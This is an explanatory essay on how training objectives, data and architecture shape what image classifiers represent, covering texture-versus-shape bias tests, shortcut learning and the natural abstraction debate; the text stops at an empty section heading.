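# How Training Objective and Data Shape What Neural Networks Represent: Texture Bias, Shortcut Learning and the Purpose-Relativity of Machine Abstractions

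## The claim that a network's abstractions depend on its purpose

An image classifier is a program that labels the object in a picture, for example as "tabby cat" or "teapot". Modern classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure sets millions of adjustable numbers inside them by working through example pictures, and no programmer writes rules for what a cat looks like. Researchers therefore have to find out after training which aspects of a picture a network relies on, and these sometimes differ from the ones people rely on.

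Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) give a well-known example in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, scan a picture with small local filters.) The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to cover a photographed cat in elephant skin. People still call the result a cat. ResNet-50, a standard CNN trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, labelled it "Indian elephant" with 64 per cent probability, and its next two guesses were indri (a lemur) and black swan. It had labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with 71 per cent probability.

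Some people conclude from results like this that machines' categories depend on the task they were trained for, and that a different task would have produced different ones. Others think that the world itself favours certain categories, that all kinds of capable learners end up with them, and that a classifier that mistakes a cat for an elephant is just not a very capable learner. Both views have mild and ambitious versions, and the mild ones are compatible.

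### Training, objectives and features

A network receives a picture as a grid of numbers. These pass through a stack of layers, each of which uses adjustable numbers to combine the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the answer. At the start of training, the adjustable numbers are more or less random, and so are the answers. A formula called the objective, or loss, scores how bad each answer is. The training procedure then changes every adjustable number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and does this repeatedly over the whole collection of pictures.

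The training objective is the nearest thing a network has to a purpose, but it differs from the purpose of the people who train it. They want a program that recognises objects, whereas the loss only measures mistakes on a particular set of labelled photographs. A network can do very well on that measure in ways its makers never intended.

A network's representation of a picture is the pattern of activity inside the network when it processes that picture. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish cues from features. A cue is a property of the object or image, such as its colour, and a feature is a property that the network has learned to compute. The wrinkles of elephant skin are a cue whether or not any network responds to them, while a network unit that becomes active for wrinkled grey surfaces computes a feature. The researchers define shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional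 form, not just its silhouette, and texture as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. A picture packed with bottles therefore counts as a texture, even though a single bottle has a shape.

Networks can be trained on the same photographs with different objectives. In *supervised* training, people label each photograph, and the loss is high when the network gives the right label a low probability. *Contrastive* training needs no labels. It makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping one and shifting the colours of the other, and the loss is low when the network represents the two copies alike and other photographs differently. Representing a property that the alterations scramble therefore does little to lower the loss.

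*Masked* training blanks out part of each picture, and the loss measures how far the network's guess at the missing part is from the original. In some versions the network guesses pixels, and in others a more compressed description. In *generative* training, the network learns what the images in the collection are like, well enough to produce new ones or to judge how probable a given one is. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with learning to tell classes apart, where any feature that separates the classes in the dataset is enough and the network doesn't need to learn what a realistic example looks like. For example, a classifier's loss doesn't reward the network for registering that a picture of a cat with elephant skin is very improbable.

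### What makes a rule a shortcut

A decision rule is any way of getting from a picture to a label, and the 2020 paper defines a shortcut by where such a rule succeeds and where it fails. Geirhos and colleagues illustrated this with a toy problem, training a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore solve the problem in at least three ways. It could go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also work on new pictures made in the same way, so testing on those pictures can't show which rule a network has learned. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that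 it had learned to go by position.

Most conceivable rules fail even on the training pictures. An overfitted rule works on the training pictures but fails on new ones from the same source. A shortcut works on both sets but fails when conditions change, while the intended rule still works.

Which solution counts as intended is in the eye of the beholder, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, even if people usually have firm expectations. Position was a real regularity in the training pictures, and nothing in them indicated that the network should use shape instead. The word "shortcut" therefore implicitly refers to somebody's purpose, namely the experimenter's. Finding a shortcut shows that the objective and the data together failed to specify what people wanted. It does not follow that the network's category is arbitrary, or that the regularity behind it is unreal.

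Texture is a harder case than position because wrinkled grey skin is part of being an elephant, while being at the top right of a picture is not part of being a star. The 2020 paper's criticism is that the network uses one true attribute as if it were the whole definition.

### Purpose-relativity and the natural abstraction hypothesis

In this debate, an abstraction is a summary of a complicated system that leaves out most of the detail and keeps what matters for some range of predictions. An engineer can ignore the electrons in a computer chip and track only voltages, then ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as a logic circuit, and still predict what the program will do.

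Purpose-relativity is the claim that the abstractions a system forms depend on what they are for. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates it with a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares, in which a player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square under it. System A earns a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. System B earns a point for every white square on the outer rim and every black square in the inner four-by-four block. Both systems see the same grid and have the same abilities, and both must use a short program, so neither can list instructions for every possible situation. The essay predicts that A will form the abstractions "top half" and "bottom half", and that B will form "rim" and "middle". This is a thought experiment, and nobody trained the two systems. Since only their goals differ, any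 difference in their abstractions would come from the goals.

The weak form of purpose-relativity is the claim that a learner's goal has some influence on which abstractions it forms. The strong form, which the essay defends, is that when two learners form the same abstractions, they do so almost entirely because their senses, constraints and goals are similar, and hardly at all because of the world. A normative version concerns which abstractions a system *ought* to form. For example, the star-and-moon network would have learned the right thing if somebody had wanted a program that sorts pictures by the object's position.

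The rival thesis is the natural abstraction hypothesis. John Wentworth, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides it into three claims:

- For most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system itself can hold all the information that is relevant far away (abstractability).
- These summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language (human-compatibility).
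- A wide variety of learners learn and use approximately the same summaries (convergence).

Wentworth's standard illustration is a box of gas, with the molecules modeled as balls that bounce around without losing energy. Their collisions are chaotic, so any small uncertainty about where they started soon grows until nothing is known about their individual positions and speeds. Only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box are still known. Anyone predicting the gas's behavior from a distance has only those quantities to work with, whatever the prediction is for.

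Chan, Lang and Jenner, in *Natural Abstractions*, break down the claim that different learners converge on similar abstractions into steps. The first two steps make a reasonable weak form of the claim, in which most learners draw on subsets of one fairly small, roughly discrete stock of abstractions. In their example of discreteness, one learner may track a rotating gear's speed and another its temperature, but learners do not track arbitrary blends, such as three parts speed to two parts temperature. In the strong form, any learner that is capable and general enough comes to use nearly the whole stock, whatever its goal. The hypothesis resembles the philosophical view that there are natural kinds, categories that follow the structure of nature and not human convention, though Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that it also admits artefacts such as cars.

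Suppose now that an experimenter trains two networks on the same photographs with different objectives. The four positions lead to different expectations.

| Position | What should happen when the objective changes and the images do not |
|---|---|
| Purpose-relativity, weak | Some features change; many may carry over. |
| Purpose-relativity, strong | Features follow the objective. Overlap remains only where both objectives reward the same distinctions or the networks are alike in some other respect. |
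| Natural abstraction, weak | Networks gain or lose features from a common stock, with no smooth range of blends in between. |
| Natural abstraction, strong | Capable, general networks keep nearly the same features, and the remaining differences shrink as capability grows. |

The two weak forms can both be true. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one commenter thinks concepts are task-specific. According to the reply, values help determine which abstractions a mind uses, but not which ones are available to choose from. An alien that watches the Earth but cares about nothing on its surface, for example, will probably have no concept of a tree. Merely finding a difference between two networks with different objectives is therefore evidence against only the strong natural abstraction hypothesis, and merely finding some overlap isn't evidence against any of the positions. It is more informative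 to ask how large the difference is, whether it consists of a missing abstraction or a blended one, and whether it fades in better networks.

One defender of the hypothesis, replying under *Abstractions are not Natural*, accepts this kind of test and says that a failure to converge under different goals and pressures would be one of the clearest refutations. The defender adds that the goals must reward fairly general abilities and that the system must actually acquire them. A network that only sorts photographs into a thousand classes might not meet this condition. Unless someone specifies in advance how general the abilities must be, the condition can excuse almost any failure to converge.

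*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 essay, takes an intermediate position. On this view, learners with similar data and pressures converge on similar abstractions, but may stop agreeing when the architecture, objective or training method changes. The essay draws an analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have the same body shape because both had to move fast through water, but squid, which hunt in the same sea without a backbone, look nothing like them. If this view is right, agreement among networks trained in similar ways is weak evidence about the world, because we would also expect it if strong purpose-relativity were true.

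### What features depend on, and what a network does with a cue

The debate is about purpose, but a network's objective is only one of the factors that shape it. Geirhos and colleagues list four: the architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimisation method, which is the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers. Changing any one of these can change what the network learns, even if the others stay the same. A convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut in the star-and-moon problem, because its design makes location hard to exploit. The most common loss for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor. Large adjustments at each training step favour simple patterns that many examples share, while small ones make it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise examples. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency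 to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The 2020 paper uses the term for the combined effect of all four factors, but here it refers to the tendencies that come from the learner itself, above all from its architecture and optimisation.

Changing the training data can change what a network represents even when the objective stays the same, so an effect of the data can be mistaken for an effect of the objective. The 2018 paper reports that the architecture that called the cat an elephant relied mostly on shape after training on pictures with scrambled textures, and the objective was classification both times. Choosing the pictures could also count as expressing a purpose. But if "purpose" covers the data, and then the architecture too, purpose-relativity means only that training affects what a network learns, which nobody disputes. Labels are a borderline case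 because they come with the data but determine what the loss rewards.

A separate question is what a network does with a given cue. The cue is *encoded* if it can be read off the representation. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity while the network itself is left unchanged. The cue is *used* if it affects the output, and *decisive* if it prevails when another cue points to a different answer. A cue can be encoded without being used, as when a network's early layers carry information about colour that the last layer does not use. It can also be used without being decisive. In the 2018 tests, the ResNet-50 mostly followed texture, but about a fifth of its answers that matched either cue matched the shape. Any cue that affects the output must leave some trace inside the network, but the trace may be too tangled for a simple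 probe to find.

The elephant-skinned cat is evidence only about which cue decided the network's answer for one picture. The network may have encoded the cat's outline well but given it too little weight. This matters for both theses because they concern the abstractions a system forms, and two networks with identical features can give opposite answers if their last layers weigh those features differently. Matching answers don't establish that two networks share abstractions, either. The defender under Wentworth's post was asked whether convergence could simply mean that different systems make the same predictions and recommend the same actions. The defender said no, because the hypothesis is about systems' internal structures, and systems with very different internal structures can behave in exactly the same way.

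## Behavioural tests that set texture against shape

An ordinary photograph of a cat can't show which cue a network uses, because the outline and the fur both indicate "cat". In their 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues first removed cues by turning photographs into black silhouettes and line drawings. People recognised far more of these than networks did, but the networks had trained on photographs, so they may have failed only because such pictures were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore kept both cues in the picture and made them conflict.

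### The cue-conflict test

The test starts from 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories. Five categories are animals, such as bears and cats, five are vehicles, such as boats and trucks, and six are everyday objects, such as clocks and ovens. The researchers also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was typically a close-up of its skin or fur, and for a bottle it was a crowd of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. Otherwise, a network might have ignored the texture of clocks only because it could not recognise it.

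Style transfer then merged an object photograph with a texture picture. The method uses a trained CNN. It describes the photograph's shape by the activity of the CNN's filters at each place in the image. It describes the picture's texture only by how strongly different filters tend to respond together, regardless of where they do so. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new image step by step until it matches the photograph's shape description and the picture's texture description.

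The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture. The score uses only the other 1,200, because shape and texture don't conflict in those 80.

Across the study, 97 observers completed 48,560 trials in nine experiments. Ten of them took the main cue-conflict test, and each saw all 1,280 images. A small square appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by the image for another 300 (the study's appendix gives 200). A noise pattern then replaced the image to limit further visual processing and make the comparison with a network fairer. Observers had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture, and stated that there was no right or wrong answer.

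The four networks, all CNNs trained on ImageNet, classified the same images. ImageNet has 1,000 narrow classes, which the researchers mapped to the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat". They then computed each network's shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

In the follow-up study by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a ResNet-50's answers matched the shape on 11.7 per cent of the images and the texture on 48.4 per cent. For 1,200 images, that is roughly 140 shape answers and 581 texture answers, and the shape bias is 11.7 ÷ (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5 per cent. The other 479 or so answers, two-fifths of the test, matched neither cue and do not affect the score.

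In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. AlexNet scored 42.9 per cent, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2. Only ten people took part, but the gap is so wide that a larger group is unlikely to have closed it. Here too, a substantial fraction of the answers matched neither shape nor texture, and Geirhos and colleagues noted that both people and networks seemed to have trouble recognising many of the images.

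The texture bias extended beyond these four networks and ImageNet. A very deep, a very wide and a very compact CNN all had it, and so did a network trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs. Its size depended on how the researchers created the conflict. In one control experiment they cut silhouettes out of the texture pictures, such as a cat shape from a picture of elephant skin. People again favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker. More recent work criticises both the images and the score, notably *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

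### What follows when texture wins

A cue-conflict test shows which cue prevails when texture and shape point to different categories, but not by how much. For example, one network might add up the evidence for each category with a weight of 51 on texture and 49 on shape, while another uses weights of 99 and 1. If both cues are equally clear in every image, both networks will choose the texture category every time and have a shape bias of zero. But the first might lose a lot of accuracy if the shapes disappeared, while the second would lose almost none.

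For the same reason, the score doesn't show which cues a network needs for ordinary recognition. In most photographs texture and shape agree, and a network may combine them. A network that classifies a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant could still depend on outlines to distinguish two animals with similar fur.

A network may encode shape well even if it goes by texture when the two conflict. Hermann and colleagues trained probes on the inner layers of networks that mostly classified images by texture, and the probes identified the shape category with high accuracy. So a low shape bias is not evidence that a network lacks an abstraction of shape.

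### How much the architecture matters

Hermann and colleagues found that replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention did not reduce its texture bias. Convolution was an obvious possible cause, because each filter covers only a small neighbourhood of the picture. With attention, the content of the picture determines how much each position draws on other positions. Under the same training settings, the attention network had a shape bias of 20.2 per cent, compared with 23.2 per cent for the ordinary ResNet-50. However, each position in the attention network drew only on a small window around it, so the result doesn't settle what happens when attention spans the whole picture.

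They also tested the CORnet models, which are based on the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. The simplest, CORnet-Z, had a shape bias of 14.9 per cent. CORnet-R, which has recurrent connections that feed activity back into the network, scored 36.7 per cent. People strongly favour shape, but CORnet-S, which scored highest of the three on a benchmark of similarity to brain recordings and behaviour, had a shape bias of only 20.3 per cent.

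Although CORnet-Z and CORnet-R differed by 22 points, all three models followed texture most of the time. Small differences between architectures mean little, because two networks of the same basic design can differ by almost 15 points. The AlexNet in the 2018 study scored 42.9 per cent, while one that Hermann and colleagues trained on the same collection with a standard procedure scored 28.2. A three-point gap between attention and convolution is therefore no reason to prefer either.

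Hermann and colleagues found a more regular pattern when they compared 16 high-performing ImageNet networks trained with the same settings. The more accurate a network was on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the higher its shape bias tended to be, but the share of texture answers showed no significant trend. The better networks apparently gained shape answers on images where weaker networks had matched neither cue, rather than losing texture answers.

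### Larger networks and larger collections

The networks of 2018 are small by later standards, and many later ones have a different design. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into patches and uses attention to relate patches across the whole picture. CLIP networks are trained contrastively on pictures and their captions, with a loss that is low when a picture and its own caption have similar representations. A trained CLIP network can classify a picture by finding the category name that fits it best.

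Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested many such networks on the original cue-conflict images. The table shows some of their scores alongside the result for ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion adjustable numbers, from *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023). Scores given as ranges varied with the wording of the category names.

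| Network | Training | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 22% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet labels | 29% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels, starting with the larger ImageNet-21k | 45% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Captions | 20–21% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Captions | 60–61% |
| The same at higher resolution, fine-tuned | Captions, then ImageNet labels | 32% |
| EVA02-CLIP-E/14+ (5 billion) | Captions | 62–66% |
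| EVA02-CLIP-8B (8 billion) | Captions | 57–58% |
| ViT-22B | Labels for 4 billion images, then ImageNet labels | 87% |
| People | | 96% |

The highest scores come from large networks trained on large datasets. ViT-22B closed most of the gap between the typical CNN's score and the human score. It was trained with supervision, the same kind of objective that had produced the texture bias in 2018, so training a network to predict labels doesn't necessarily make it follow texture. But ViT-22B's training images and labels were also different, so this result can't show how much of the improvement came from the network's size and how much from the data.

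Within a family of models, the trend is less steady. EVA02-CLIP-8B is larger than EVA02-CLIP-E/14+ and recognised one of the two cues about as often or slightly more often, but its shape bias was lower. Two studies of CLIP's robustness, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) and *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), concluded that size alone does not explain CLIP's shape bias. A network can also score higher without being larger. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that shape bias rose with each increase in the degree of adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures altered slightly to fool it.

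Both CLIP studies speculate that training to match pictures to text may be responsible. The CLIP ResNet-50 is evidence against this as a full explanation, because it was trained to match pictures to captions, as the CLIP transformers were, yet scored slightly below the ImageNet ResNet-50. However, the robustness studies report a strong shape bias in CLIP networks with CNN encoders, which conflicts with the low scores that Gavrikov and colleagues measured for the ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 versions. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it would be rash to credit captions alone. The effect of architecture may also depend on the training. Swapping convolution for local attention made almost no difference on ImageNet, whereas about 40 points separate the CLIP ResNet-50 from the CLIP ViT-L/14, though these two also differ in size.

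Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower task, can undo much of the gain in shape bias. The CLIP transformer in the table fell from about 60 per cent to 32 after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and *A Closer Look* also found that CLIP's shape bias weakened. But *Toward a Holistic Evaluation* found that the shape bias survived when the fine-tuning used ImageNet pictures with a contrastive objective, which suggests that the objective matters and not just the pictures. ViT-22B is harder to explain, since its last round of training was also on ImageNet and it still scored 87 per cent. Perhaps fine-tuning changes a very large network less, but the scores alone can't establish this.

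Results from 2026 don't show a uniform move to shape either. Kim and colleagues trained a simple ImageNet classifier on top of each of three OpenCLIP transformers, which had learned from about two billion captioned images, and left the transformers unchanged. They found no clear preference for shape on the cue-conflict images, and the scores for two of the three did not differ significantly from 50 per cent. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used new conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Standard networks still mostly followed texture, but adding language guidance during training shifted them markedly towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found a texture bias in traditional CNNs and much more reliance on shape in generative models. The results also varied considerably between object categories, so an average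 can hide the fact that a network follows shape for some objects and texture for others.

The top shape-bias scores are far higher than in 2018, and they have risen as scale and data have increased. No simple law connects shape bias to scale or data, because the networks with the top scores usually differ from the others in several ways at once.

### Changing the cue by changing the prompt

A vision-language model joins a vision encoder, often a CLIP transformer, to a large language model so that users can ask questions about pictures. Gavrikov and colleagues gave such models the cue-conflict images with the question "Which option best describes the image?" and a lettered list of the 16 categories. Most scored between 53 and 74 per cent. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision scored 64.1, and OpenAI's GPT-4V was an outlier at 47.9. When the researchers asked for a short description instead, the average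 rose only from 61.6 to 63.9 per cent. These models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are several generations old.

Models with a larger language model did not reliably rely more on shape. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, the shape score on the lettered question fell from 59.2 per cent to 57.2 and then 56.0 as the language model grew from 7 to 13 to 34 billion parameters.

The researchers then changed only the wording of the prompt, not the models. One prompt asked the model to identify the primary shape in the image, and another asked for the primary texture. They also had a second language model write new prompts, told it the resulting scores, and let it try again. Across all these prompts, the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49 to 72 per cent, compared with 68 for the neutral question. Prompts for texture moved the score further than prompts for shape. The share of answers that matched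 either cue hardly changed, so the model was giving the texture answer more often, not just failing on pictures it had previously classified by shape. The automated search used the test images themselves, so it shows that such prompts exist but not that they would work equally well on other pictures.

The same weights can therefore produce quite different scores with different prompts. A prompt expresses a purpose in the everyday sense of what the user wants from the picture, and here it partly determined which cue the model relied on. But training had already formed the model's features before the prompt was given. Defenders of natural abstractions can easily accept that purpose affects how a model uses its abstractions in this way.

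It also suggests that the vision encoder passes on information about both cues. Gavrikov and colleagues found further signs of this when they compared whole models with their encoders. The models' shape bias was up to 7.4 points higher or 9.5 points lower than the encoder's alone, and their errors only partly overlapped. The choice between the cues seems to happen mostly in the language model, whose output then shows little sign of the other cue. LLaVA-NeXT 7B typically assigned almost all the probability to one option, and its two most probable options were the shape and the texture in only 17.7 per cent of cases.

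No prompt made InternVL-Chat follow texture as consistently as the ResNet-50 of 2018 did. Altering the images shifted its bias far more than changing the prompt did, but reduced its accuracy. Adding heavy noise raised its shape bias to about 92 per cent, while cutting the image into small patches and shuffling them lowered it to 6 per cent.

People are also hard to redirect from shape to texture. In two of the control experiments in the 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues gave new groups of observers explicit instructions. Those told to ignore the texture answered almost exactly as the neutral group had. Those told to ignore the shape and click on the texture understood the task but found it extremely difficult, and Gavrikov and colleagues estimate that they still had a shape bias of roughly 70 per cent.

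## Behavioural tests that remove one cue at a time

A network that follows texture when the cues conflict may still depend on shape in ordinary photographs. A suppression test checks this more directly by weakening one cue and measuring how much accuracy the network loses. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on people and twelve networks, and concluded that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and depend mostly on local shape (the contours of an object's parts). Two studies from 2026 dispute their method, and one of them concludes that CNNs rely most on texture.

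### Complaints about the hybrid images

Burgert and colleagues made three criticisms of how Geirhos and colleagues ran the cue-conflict test. One is that style transfer carries over more than texture. In an image that combines the shape of a boat with the texture of a chair, some of the chair's colour and parts of its contours survive, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to those rather than to the texture.

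Style transfer also covers the whole picture, including the background, whereas the shape takes up only part of it. A CNN pools evidence from all positions, so more of it favours the texture category. The networks preferred texture less strongly in the 2018 silhouette control, which supports this objection.

The remaining complaint is that the human observers answered by clicking on silhouette icons, so unsure observers may have picked the one whose outline matched the picture. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their experiment, but they didn't repeat the cue-conflict test with written names, so the size of this effect is unknown. It could explain some of the human preference for shape, but not the networks' preference for texture, since the networks never saw the icons.

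They also had a more general objection, that a cue can win a conflict merely because it is conspicuous.

### How much accuracy remains

For their own test, Burgert and colleagues chose 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but leaves strong edges fairly sharp. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale, and disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A three-by-three grid disturbs global shape, the overall arrangement of the object, while a six-by-six grid also breaks up its parts.

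Twenty people saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, in only one of its five versions, and then chose a category name or "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if it assigned more than half of the total probability to the right category. The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
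|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 (a compact CNN) | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about as much accuracy without texture as without global shape, and far more without local shape. People also lost the most accuracy without local shape, but much less than the network did. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the apparent texture bias reported in 2018 was a reliance on local shape.

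The two ResNet-50 networks have the same architecture, so the difference between 28 and 62 per cent must come from training. The modern recipe trains for longer and alters the photographs more heavily, for example by pasting a patch of one into another. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such alterations can resemble the suppression used in the test. The network trained this way may have learned to use other cues, or it may only be more familiar with broken-up images.

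Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, the researchers drew the same seams onto unshuffled photographs. With an eight-by-eight grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54 per cent with the seams alone and 7 per cent with shuffling. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent CNN, scored 91 and 35 per cent. Shuffling therefore lowers accuracy more than the seams alone do. But the seams alone removed nearly half of the standard ResNet-50's accuracy, so the 28 per cent in the table probably exaggerates how much that network needs local shape.

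The suppressions also differed in strength. By the researchers' measures, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture and 80 per cent of the shape, while the six-by-six shuffle left all of the texture and only 18 per cent of the shape. A larger loss of accuracy after shuffling is therefore unsurprising.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

A suppression test doesn't need images that combine two categories, so researchers can use it where a cue-conflict test makes little sense. The project began as an attempt to compare networks trained on everyday photographs with networks trained on satellite images, according to *New Study Challenges Long-Held Assumption About How AI “Sees” Images*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where part of the team works.

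Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five datasets each for everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images. They suppressed each cue with increasing strength and rescaled accuracy so that zero was chance level and one was the accuracy on intact images. The networks for photographs depended most on local shape. Those for medical images depended more on colour, which helps to distinguish tissues and skin lesions, except in chest X-rays, which have none. The networks for aerial and satellite images, where fields and residential areas look like textures, relied on texture more than the others did. They also lost accuracy without colour.

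Averaged over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the network kept 62 per cent of its accuracy without texture and 24 per cent without local shape. It relied more on local shape than on texture for 88 per cent of the classes. It relied unusually little on local shape for some classes, including corn, zebra, spider's web, guacamole and stone wall.

When the satellite networks were first trained on ImageNet, they lost up to 7 per cent more under shape suppression and up to 20 per cent less under texture or colour suppression, but the broad pattern for satellite images remained.

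The networks relied on different cues even though the architecture was fixed and the loss was nearly always the same, so convolution alone does not make a network rely on texture. Because the images and labels both changed, this does not show that the objective made the difference. A supporter of natural abstractions could say that each network learned the regularities that really distinguish the things in its images, and that farmland does differ from forest in texture.

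The comparison is also uneven in two ways. First, most of the photograph networks in the main results were pretrained on ImageNet, whereas the medical and satellite networks were trained from scratch. Photograph networks trained from scratch were more sensitive to the loss of texture and colour. Second, the same filter may destroy more information in a satellite image, where a house is a few pixels wide, than in a close-up of a dog.

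### Unequal cues and misleading ratios

In March 2026, Kim and colleagues agreed that the cue-conflict test is unreliable, but they were not satisfied with the suppression test either. They found that, across categories, how well networks recognised shapes in the hybrid images mainly tracked how well they recognised edge drawings. If the hybrids conveyed the shape of whole objects, it should have tracked how well they recognised silhouettes. Results for texture also correlated with results on pure shapes, which suggests that some shape had leaked into the textures.

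The shape cue was also generally clearer than the texture cue. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture category of hybrid images. They got 78 per cent of the shapes right but only 42 per cent of the textures. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. In some images the texture is clearer, as when elephant skin makes the shape of a keyboard almost impossible to see.

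This finding weakens the 2018 comparison's evidence about people more than its evidence about networks. People may have answered by shape partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was. The networks mostly answered by texture in the same images, so the textures were not as hard for them to identify.

Another problem is that shape bias is a ratio, so it does not measure how often a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent has a shape bias of 80 per cent. So does one that names them in 80 and 20 per cent, although it recognises each cue ten times as often. A network's shape bias can even rise while its recognition of shape gets worse, if its recognition of texture falls by a larger proportion.

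Kim and colleagues also object to scoring networks on a restricted set of labels. Suppose a network's best guess is "rabbit" and its next is "cat". Rabbit is not one of the 16 categories, so the test counts the answer as "cat". Without the restriction, ImageNet CNNs named the shape category in an average of 4 per cent of the hybrids and the texture category in 21 per cent. With the restriction, they named the shape in 20 per cent and the texture in 30 per cent. However, the restriction keeps the comparison with people fair, because they also had only 16 options. It also doesn't explain the texture bias, since lifting it lowers the shape bias of a standard ResNet-50 from 22 per cent to 18 or 19.

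As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS, a collection of 6,000 pictures, each with only one cue. For ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, the pictures show white contours on a black background. For ten categories with distinctive textures, such as strawberries, they show rearranged patches from inside the object. People identified 99 per cent of the shapes and 87 per cent of the textures.

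The network ranks all the ImageNet labels for each picture, and its sensitivity to a cue is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct label:

sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ (1/rank of the correct label)

N is the number of pictures. A correct label contributes 1 if the network ranks it first, 1/2 if second, and 1/100 if hundredth, so near misses get partial credit. Each of the two cues has its own score, so a network can do well or badly on both.

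A standard ResNet-50 was about equally sensitive to shape (0.56) and texture (0.57), although the same kind of network had a texture bias of 77 per cent on the cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues see the similar sensitivities as support for the finding that ResNet-50 does not rely heavily on texture.

Shape bias is a ratio, so adversarial training can raise it even while sensitivity to shape falls. The most strongly adversarially trained ResNet-50 tested on a common measure of perturbation size had a shape bias of 74 per cent on the hybrids, compared with 22 per cent for the standard network. But its sensitivity to shape was only 0.43 and its sensitivity to texture 0.50, both below the standard network's scores. The earlier finding that shape bias rises with adversarial training therefore doesn't prove that these networks recognise shapes better.

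Architecture made a clear difference on the new benchmark. BagNet-9, a CNN whose features each draw on only nine by nine pixels, had a sensitivity of 0.05 to shape and 0.72 to texture. Across the CNNs, sensitivity to shape tended to increase with the area that a feature could draw on.

REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Its shapes and textures come from different categories, so the preference score compares how well a model recognises hourglass outlines with how well it recognises strawberry skin. Choosing different categories could change the score. When Kim and colleagues used less distinctive categories, most of the effects they expected from shape-focused training were no longer statistically significant. The white outlines on black are also unlike anything in ImageNet, as were the line drawings used in 2018.

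Kim and colleagues validated their benchmark by checking that it showed the expected effects of various training methods. They criticise the test by Burgert and colleagues for not showing all of these effects, such as a shift towards shape after contrastive training, but this counts against the test only if the expectations are right. Their objection that suppression leaves some low-level texture behind is stronger, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. However, a suppression test measures a separate loss for each cue, so it can show that a network depends on more than one cue.

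### Matching the damage

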